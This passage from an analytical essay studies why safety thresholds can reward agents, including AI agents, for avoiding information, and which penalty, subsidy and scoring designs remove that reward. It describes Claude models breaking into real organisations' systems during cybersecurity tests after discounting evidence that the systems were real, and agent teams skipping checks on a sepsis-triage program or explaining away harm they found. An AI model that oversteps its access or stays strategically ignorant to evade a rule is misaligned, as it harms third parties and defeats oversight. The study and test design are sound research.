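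A single observation is not enough to tell them apart, but the theory suggests an experiment that would be: comparing how often an agent switches on the noisy sensor at two starting beliefs, one on either side of the 0.1 threshold. The experiment then repeats the comparison with the threshold replaced by a penalty of 60 for each collision, detected or not. The table collects the sensor's values from the earlier examples.

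| | Starting belief 0.08 | Starting belief 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Action forbidden above a belief of 0.1 | −1.49 | +4.37 |
| Charge of 60 for each collision | +2.35 | +2.93 |

An agent with an incentive to stay ignorant would leave the sensor off only in the top left cell. A hasty agent, or one that did not understand the sensor, would have no more reason to leave it off there than in the other cells. The bottom row is a control condition that keeps the sensor, the effort and the danger the same but removes the reward for ignorance. Without it, an experimenter might mistake greater caution at a belief of 0.12 for a response to the rule.

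The experimenter could separate haste from inability by switching the sensor on and giving the agent the reading. Under the charge, an agent that had only been hasty would now take the detour after an alarm. One that still took the short route either did not understand the alarm or could not work out how to respond. Exley and Kessler's study includes both kinds of control for people. It removes the participant's own stake in some conditions and shows everyone the payments in others.

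### Language models that can choose to look

The Gemini training run concerned whether a model reports a shortcut it knows about. It doesn't show whether a model would decline to find out about harm.

*Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* (Hua, 2026) sets out a more direct test of this. A language model plays a version of the 2007 game and can reveal the payments for free before it chooses. In a control condition, all the money goes to the decision-maker, so the information has no moral importance. Hua would count a result as moral wiggle room only if the model both revealed the payments less often when another party could be hurt than in the control and chose selfishly more often when the payments were hidden.

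The study varies the model's instructions. In one version, the model only has to complete the task. In others, it has to maximise the decision-maker's payment, follow widely accepted norms of fairness, or consider that several norms might apply. In another, it has to assume that outside observers will judge its choice and record their judgement, and an exploratory version adds information about how people judge such choices. None of the prompts mentions whether to look.

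A model prompted to maximise payment resembles an agent with no safety constraint. The prompts about outside judgement are closer to a penalty only for detected harm, although Hua specifies that the judgement has no further consequences. No prompt combines a goal of earning money with a ban on harm the model knows about, the combination that rewards ignorance under a belief threshold.

This omission matters because Hua predicts that the model, having no self-image to protect, will not avoid information. The delivery robot has no self-image either, yet it leaves its sensor off. If the model looks equally often in both conditions, this could mean that avoiding information requires a self-image, or only that none of the prompts rewarded ignorance.

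The payments may also weaken the test. In Hua's plan, both options have the same expected payment for the decision-maker before the model looks. In the 2007 game, participants knew from the start that option A paid them more, so they could stay ignorant and still take the extra dollar. Without information about which option pays more, the model cannot do this.

Hua plans 40 runs for each combination of prompt and condition, and another 40 if the first results differ by at least 10 percentage points or remain unclear. Even with 80 runs each, the margin of error on a difference between two rates near 50% is about 15 points. The study could detect a large effect, but it could easily miss one of 10 points, which Hua treats as meaningful. The margin would be smaller if the model almost always looked.

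A search found no published results. The registry entry from January 2026 listed the study as in development, with a planned end date of 31 December 2026.

Tafveez's experiments on inspecting safety evidence are closer to a real safety decision, but the model has to give something up to see the evidence. A direct test would let the model see the evidence without giving anything up, and would apply a rule only if the model had seen it.

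### Teams that check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure to check that arises when several agents share a job. It compares a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team has a project manager, which divides the work, and eight coders, which each build one part.

In one task, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents' goals are to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. They cannot achieve both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

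The teams gave up more safety than the single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with the older Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on another task.

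Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and label whether any agent tested the complete program, found that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams were less likely to check for such failures. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

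The safety goal is closest to an expected-cost constraint, because it concerns the share of sepsis cases the finished program actually catches. A team would gain nothing under that goal by staying ignorant. The study also had no rule that penalised an agent for finding a problem, so it is not evidence of information avoidance. Part of the failure came after an agent had already seen the harm, so avoiding information cannot explain that part.

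Lack of general ability is an unlikely explanation, because the same model did much better alone. But a coder in a team may have been less able to check, because the coders worked on separate parts and, in the basic setup, received no direct messages from one another. One that finished early might have had no complete program to test. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that staying within an assigned task can be a reasonable way to follow instructions.

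Coders could still have an incentive not to look for faults if finding one means extra work. An experimenter could test for this by giving every coder the complete program and a ready-made test. In half the teams, a coder who found a fault would have to repair it, while in the others a separate agent would repair it. If coders ran the test less often when they would have to repair any fault themselves, they would be avoiding what it might show. If they skipped it equally often in both kinds of team, the more likely explanation would be haste or a narrow view of their job.

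The people who avoided information when choosing between two charities had nothing to gain for themselves, but looking would have forced them to make a difficult trade-off. Similarly, a team doesn't have to face the conflict between its two goals if it never tests the complete sepsis program. But the single agents faced the same conflict and checked more often, so disliking the trade-off cannot be the whole explanation.

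### Evidence that the models did see

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents involved neglected inference rather than a failure to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. In September the company disclosed a fourth case, which its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

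The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The company also commissioned METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to investigate with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

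The model faced a belief threshold because its task was to attack a simulated system, and attacking a real one without permission was wrong. A model that concluded its target was real would have had to stop, so it had something to lose by reaching that conclusion. Deimen and Rivera Mora's theory of chosen beliefs shows how an agent could gain by resisting such a conclusion.

But a model could also have reached a low estimate honestly. Suppose the testers' assurance left a 1 in 1,000 chance that the systems were real, and the model then saw evidence that was 50 times as likely if they were real than if they weren't. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to only about 5%. The model's inference would have been correct, and its mistake would have been accepting a 5% chance of breaking into somebody's computers. In legal terms, that is closer to recklessness than to negligence, because the model would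 have known about the risk.

Haste and inability are also possible causes. A model concentrating on its task might overlook an odd detail, and one that had seen many simulations might have learned that realistic details mean little. Anthropic found that the models discounted the evidence, which is compatible with any of these causes.

A controlled version would use a sealed copy of the test with the same signs that the systems were real. The experimenters would tell half the models that attacking real systems was forbidden, and the other half that the owners had given permission, so the second group could continue the task even if the systems were real. They would ask each model how likely it was that the systems were real. Lower estimates in the first group would be evidence that the models were resisting an inconvenient conclusion. If the estimates were equally low in both groups, the cause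 would be how the models read the evidence or how much they trusted what the testers had told them.

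## Ways to remove the reward for ignorance

A limit on true harm, set in advance, gives an agent no reason to stay ignorant. The most direct remedy is therefore to hold the agent responsible for the harm it causes, whatever it believed beforehand. This only works if somebody finds out about the harm and the agent can bear the penalty. Otherwise, designers have to change the threshold, the penalty or the agent's access to information.

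### Charging for the harm itself

Suppose the delivery robot loses 60 for every person it hits, and no rule forbids either route. If it starts with a belief of 0.08, the noisy sensor is worth +2.35 to it. Lawyers call this arrangement strict liability, meaning that whoever causes an injury pays for it, however careful they were. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) and a paper by Kaplow and Shavell from the same year studied whether liability leads people to find out about the risks they create. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), both papers found that strict liability leads people who care only about average gains and losses to gather as much information as is best for society.

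A designer who can't check every trip can investigate a random sample. If investigators examine 5% of trips, and the robot can neither predict nor influence which ones, then a penalty of 1,200 for each collision they find averages 60 for each collision that occurs. If some harm may leave no trace, the designer can withhold the reward until it is clear that nothing went wrong, much as Everitt and colleagues suggest for tasks whose completion is hard to observe. This gives the robot a reason to produce evidence, though it may overvalue that evidence, as it did when the designer assumed the worst about missing readings.

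Large charges are a problem if the company behind the robot cannot pay them. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) models a firm that pays to gather evidence about a new product until it decides to launch or abandon it. A regulator can fine the firm only if the product does damage, and a cap keeps the fine below the full damage. Even if the regulator always imposes the maximum fine, the firm launches on weaker evidence of safety than the regulator would want. This result holds if the ratio of harm to benefit for society is higher than the ratio of the maximum fine to profit for the firm.

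When the robot's charge is capped at 30, the noisy sensor is worth only 0.43 to the robot. If running the sensor reduced the reward by 1 unit per trip, the robot would leave it off, although the designer would want it on.

Poggi and Strulovici propose a fine that falls as the firm's evidence of safety gets stronger. The robot's company could pay 30 for a collision if the sensor gave an alarm or was off, and nothing if the sensor was on and gave no alarm. The sensor would then be worth 0.91. Liability that depends on knowledge usually rewards ignorance, but this version doesn't, because the company pays the full fine when it has no reading.

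Insurance can bring back the reward for ignorance even under strict liability. A firm that has not investigated its product might pay a premium of 50. If it investigates and the insurer bases the premium on the results, the premium might become 10 or 90 with equal probability. A firm that dislikes uncertainty would rather keep paying 50, unless the information helps it prevent enough accidents to outweigh the added risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that information can have negative value to such a firm.

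### Charging for the probability of harm

If harm is too rare or too slow to penalize when it happens, a regulator can penalize the risk at the time of the decision. Pozzi and colleagues suggest a penalty proportional to the probability of failure. For the delivery robot, this could be a penalty of 60p for each short trip, where p is the probability the robot assigns to someone being there. The robot receives this penalty whether or not it hits anyone.

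The robot then switches routes at p = 0.1, as under the threshold, but its attitude to the sensor changes. Starting from 0.08, it expects

without looking: 10 − 60 × 0.08 = 5.20

with the noisy sensor: 0.752 × (10 − 60 × 0.0213) + 0.248 × 4 = 7.55

The sensor is worth +2.35, exactly as under a charge for each collision.

The charge has to be proportional to p. Suppose a regulator who is especially worried about high risks charges 600p² instead. The robot still switches at 0.1, where both charges equal 6. At a starting belief of 0.05, it loses 1.5 on a short trip and keeps 8.5. A sensor that will move its belief to 0 or 0.1 with equal probability would leave it with 10 or 4, an average of 7, so it would rather not look. Under the proportional charge, it gets 7 with or without the sensor. A threshold is the extreme case of a charge that gets steeper, since the charge is zero up to 0.1 and prohibitive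 beyond.

This remedy needs an accurate risk estimate that the agent's own training cannot lower. It also requires putting a numerical value on harm, which a regulator who sets a threshold never has to do explicitly.

### A penalty for failure and a subsidy for repair

Pozzi and colleagues work out a scheme of payments for the manager in their repair example, who loses 3 repair costs in a failure while society loses 10. The manager will choose the regulator's threshold of 0.1 voluntarily if a repair, after a subsidy s, costs one tenth as much as a failure after a penalty f. With both measured in repair costs,

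(1 − s) / (3 + f) = 0.1

Many pairs of s and f satisfy this, so Pozzi and colleagues add the condition that the penalties must pay for the subsidies. They assume that 65% of structures start below the threshold, with an average failure probability of 0.04, and that the other 35% need repair. The balance is then

0.65 × 0.04 × f = 0.35 × s

and the solution is a penalty of about 4.02 repair costs and a subsidy of about 30% of a repair.

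A repair now costs the manager 0.70 and a failure 7.02, both 70% of what society loses. The manager's expected loss from the best decision is therefore also 70% of society's, with or without a measurement. Since a measurement's value is the amount by which it reduces expected loss, it is worth 70% as much to the manager as to society. At P = 0.1, a measurement worth 0.34 of a repair to society is worth about 0.24 to the manager. The manager no longer avoids free information, but would turn down this measurement at a price of 0.30. The regulator can close the gap by paying the manager 30% of what the information is worth to society.

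Other pairs of payments give the same threshold with a different interest in information.

| Scheme | Cost of repair to manager | Cost of failure to manager | Manager's value of information, as a share of society's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 7, no subsidy | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| Penalty of 4.02, subsidy of 0.30 | 0.70 | 7.02 | 70% |
| No penalty, subsidy of 0.70 | 0.30 | 3 | 30% |

A subsidy makes both kinds of mistake cheaper for the manager, who then has less reason to pay to avoid them.

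The regulator has to know the manager's own losses to set these payments. If the manager's loss from a failure were 1 instead of 3, the balanced scheme would put the switch at 0.14 instead of 0.1. The budget also balances only for the assumed mix of structures, and Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the extra payment for information.

The calculation is much harder when a system has several owners. Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma (2024), in *Subsidy design for better social outcomes*, study systems in which each owner maintains one part, everyone suffers if the system fails, and all the owners see the result of any inspection. Suppose two pumps protect a building and one working pump is enough. Owner B's pump is broken, and owner A's is broken with probability 0.4. A flood would cost each owner 10, and a repair would cost A 5 and B 3. Without an inspection, B repairs its pump because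 3 is less than its expected flood loss of 4, and A does nothing. If an inspection shows that A's pump is broken too, a flood is certain unless somebody acts. B can then refuse to repair its own pump and wait for A to pay for a repair, so A has a reason to oppose even a free inspection.

Balcan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest subsidy that prevents this behaviour is computationally hard in general. A regulator who oversees many similar systems can instead learn a good subsidy from a manageable number of past cases.

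### Thresholds that depend on the information available

Li and Pozzi consider a threshold that varies with the information available to the agent. With thresholds of 44% and 52%, information avoidance weakens but does not disappear.

For the delivery robot, such a rule can narrow the range of starting beliefs at which it avoids the sensor, but may not eliminate it. Under the single threshold of 0.1, the robot avoids the noisy sensor at any starting belief between 0.027 and 0.1. Below 0.027, even an alarm leaves its belief under the threshold. If the threshold is instead 0.05 with the sensor off and 0.1 with it on, the robot avoids the sensor only between 0.027 and 0.05. At 0.04, for instance, the sensor is still worth −1.34. Lowering the sensor-off threshold to 0.027 would end the avoidance of this sensor. For a perfect sensor, only a sensor-off threshold of zero would end it, because an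 alarm always rules out the short route.

The looser threshold also gives the robot a reason to use useless sensors. At a starting belief of 0.08, the robot earns 4 with no sensor. If it switches on a sensor that is right only 51% of the time, its belief barely moves, but it qualifies for the looser threshold and earns 10. It would give up to 6 in reward for a sensor that prevents no collisions. A regulator who adopts this remedy has to specify which sensors qualify a robot for the looser threshold.

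### Requiring the observation or paying for it

A regulator can also require the agent to gather information. Pozzi and colleagues cite the Los Angeles building code as one that requires data. Requiring the delivery robot under the 0.1 threshold to use a noisy sensor would prevent four in five collisions.

The requirement doesn't change the robot's incentive. The robot would still gain from a worse sensor, a badly aimed one or a reading it could ignore, so the regulator has to specify the accuracy and somebody has to check it. Pozzi and colleagues mention a more ambitious rule, under which a code would set a formula for the value of information to society and force agents to buy any information that costs less than that value. They expect this to be controversial.

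To get the robot to look, the designer can add enough reward to make up for what it loses by looking. The robot loses 1.49 per trip with the noisy sensor, 0.48 with the perfect one, and 2.65 with the sensor that is right 57% of the time, so the designer might have to add the most reward for a sensor that does less good. A flat bonus for using any sensor would not help, since the robot could collect it by using a sensor that is right 51% of the time and lose nothing.

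Rewarding accuracy avoids this. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) analyses payments that depend on how well an agent's reported probability matches what happens. The agent acquires information when the expected gain in payment exceeds the information's cost. Suppose the designer subtracts w times the squared error of the robot's estimate from its reward. Without a sensor, the average squared error is 0.0736, and the noisy sensor reduces it by 0.0105. That reduction makes up for the lost 1.49 once w exceeds about 142. For the perfect sensor, which removes the error, w only has to exceed 6.5.

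These figures assume that the robot cannot misreport its estimate. If it can, w has to exceed about 240 for the robot to report honestly. The designer also has to find out whether someone was on the short route for every scored trip, even when the robot took the detour.

Designers can gather the information themselves. *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (2025) studies a principal who sets incentives for an agent that knows more than she does and may reveal what it knows only imprecisely. The principal can also pay for a separate source of information, and the paper finds that she stops buying it when the price gets too high. For the delivery robot, a fixed camera could supply the estimate for the threshold. The robot could then no longer keep the estimate at 0.08 by leaving its own sensor off.

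### Dividing the charge by the detection rate

When a designer detects only some of the harm, a traditional answer is to raise the penalty for the harm they do detect. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this the multiplier principle, under which the penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of punishment. If passers-by report 40% of the robot's collisions whatever the robot does, a penalty of 150 per report averages 60 per collision, and the noisy sensor is again worth +2.35.

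The principle can fail when the robot influences the detection rate. Suppose the log records every collision while the sensor is on, but passers-by report only 10% of collisions while the sensor is off.

| Charge for each detected collision | Reward with sensor off | Reward with noisy sensor on | Worth of sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9.52 | 7.55 | −1.97 |
| 600 | 5.20 | 4.00 | −1.20 |
| 60 with the sensor on, 600 with it off | 5.20 | 7.55 | +2.35 |

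Raising every charge to 600 does not get the robot to turn the sensor on. The sensor prevents four in five collisions but makes each remaining one ten times as likely to be detected, so a robot that takes the detour only after alarms is charged twice as often as it would be with the sensor off. At 600, it has to take the detour on every trip to avoid the charges.

The last row works because the designer sets the multiplier separately for each case. Craswell distinguishes this from a multiplier based on the average detection rate and from a constant fine, and notes that real legal systems mostly use those two. He mainly considers settings where better behaviour makes punishment less likely. An average multiplier does so badly for the robot because switching on the sensor is better behaviour but makes punishment more likely. Even separate multipliers work only if the designer knows the detection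 rate and it stays above zero.

An agent may also put effort into avoiding being caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best when offenders can reduce their chance of being caught. Suppose an offender who spends x on concealment is caught with probability 1/(1 + x). If the fine is 4, the offender does best to spend 1, which lowers the probability to a half. If the fine is 16, the offender does best to spend 3, which lowers it to a quarter. Quadrupling the fine only doubles the expected payment, from 2 to 4, and triples the spending on concealment.

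The higher fine in this example still deters, because offending costs more in total. *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates* (Friehe and Miceli, 2016) shows that a higher fine can increase crime, but only if the enforcement authority responds by reducing its effort. Raising the robot's charge and then cutting back on investigations could have the same effect.

### The case for keeping a threshold

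A threshold is easy to audit because an inspector only has to compare one estimate with one limit. The inspector can do this before anyone gets hurt, without knowing how much weight to give harm or what the agent stands to gain.

The effect of a charge depends on the agent's gains and losses. The charge of 60 makes the robot switch to the detour at a belief of 0.1 only because the short route earns 6 more than the detour. If an urgent parcel raised the reward for the short route to 30, the robot would take that route at any belief up to 0.43. At a reward of 70, it would drive into a person it knew was there, since 70 − 60 is still more than 4. In both cases, a threshold of 0.1 would stop the robot from taking the short route above that belief, so it caps the risk in each situation even if the regulator doesn't know the agent's gains and losses.

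However, the cap applies only to the agent's current estimate of the risk, so the robot can still comply by leaving its sensor off.

Liu's *Constraining to Motivate* (2021) gives another argument for hard limits. An expert whose career depends on how decisions look may skip laborious research and choose whatever is politically safe. Removing some options changes how the remaining ones reflect on the expert, and can restore the incentive to do the research. But this argument supports limits that don't depend on what the expert finds, whereas the robot's threshold removes an option because of what the robot finds.

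A designer could combine a charge of 60 with a threshold of 0.1. For an ordinary parcel, the threshold then changes nothing, because the charge already makes the robot switch at 0.1, and the noisy sensor is worth +2.35. For the urgent parcel with a reward of 30, the threshold restricts the robot, and at a starting belief of 0.08 the sensor is worth −2.61. The combination protects people from a robot with unusually strong reasons to take the short route, but that robot also gains from not using the sensor. A designer who keeps the threshold as a backup should therefore also require the robot to use the sensor.

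### Testing a constraint with a free sensor

A designer can test a constraint in simulation before using it. The designer finds the agent's best reward under the constraint with no sensor, then with a sensor that is always on and carries no reward penalty, and subtracts the first reward from the second. The sensor must stay on because an agent that could switch it off would never do worse than without it, and the comparison would hide any reason to avoid the sensor.

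The designer then repeats the comparison across starting beliefs and sensors. Very weak sensors are useful because they should be worth almost nothing, so a large positive or negative value reveals a jump. The table shows how much the sensor that is right 51% of the time is worth to the robot.

| Starting belief | Threshold of 0.1 | Charge of 60 times the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
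| 0.099 | −2.95 | +0.08 |
| 0.101 | +3.05 | +0.08 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who tested only 0.08 and 0.12 with this sensor would miss the problem, so the starting beliefs need to be close together.

A designer can use a shortcut to check rules that depend only on the agent's current belief. The designer calculates the best reward the agent can expect at evenly spaced beliefs and compares each one with the average of its two neighbours. If it is higher than that average, some signal would lower the agent's expected reward there. At beliefs of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11, the threshold gives rewards of 10, 10 and 4, and the middle one exceeds the average of 7. The proportional charge gives 4.6, 4 and 4, and the middle one is below the average of 4.3. Two other kinds of rule need the full comparison. The shortcut would give false warnings about a limit that applies once, in advance, and it would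 miss the problem with a charge for recorded harm, which depends on whether the log is running.

With a trained agent, a negative value for a sensor might mean only that the agent learned poorly with the extra input. The designer can check by running the same comparison with a penalty for true harm. Under that penalty, the true value of a free sensor cannot be negative, so a clearly negative result would point to a fault in the training. The designer should also measure true harm in every run. A fall in reward is most worrying when harm falls too, because the agent is then losing reward by using information that protects people.
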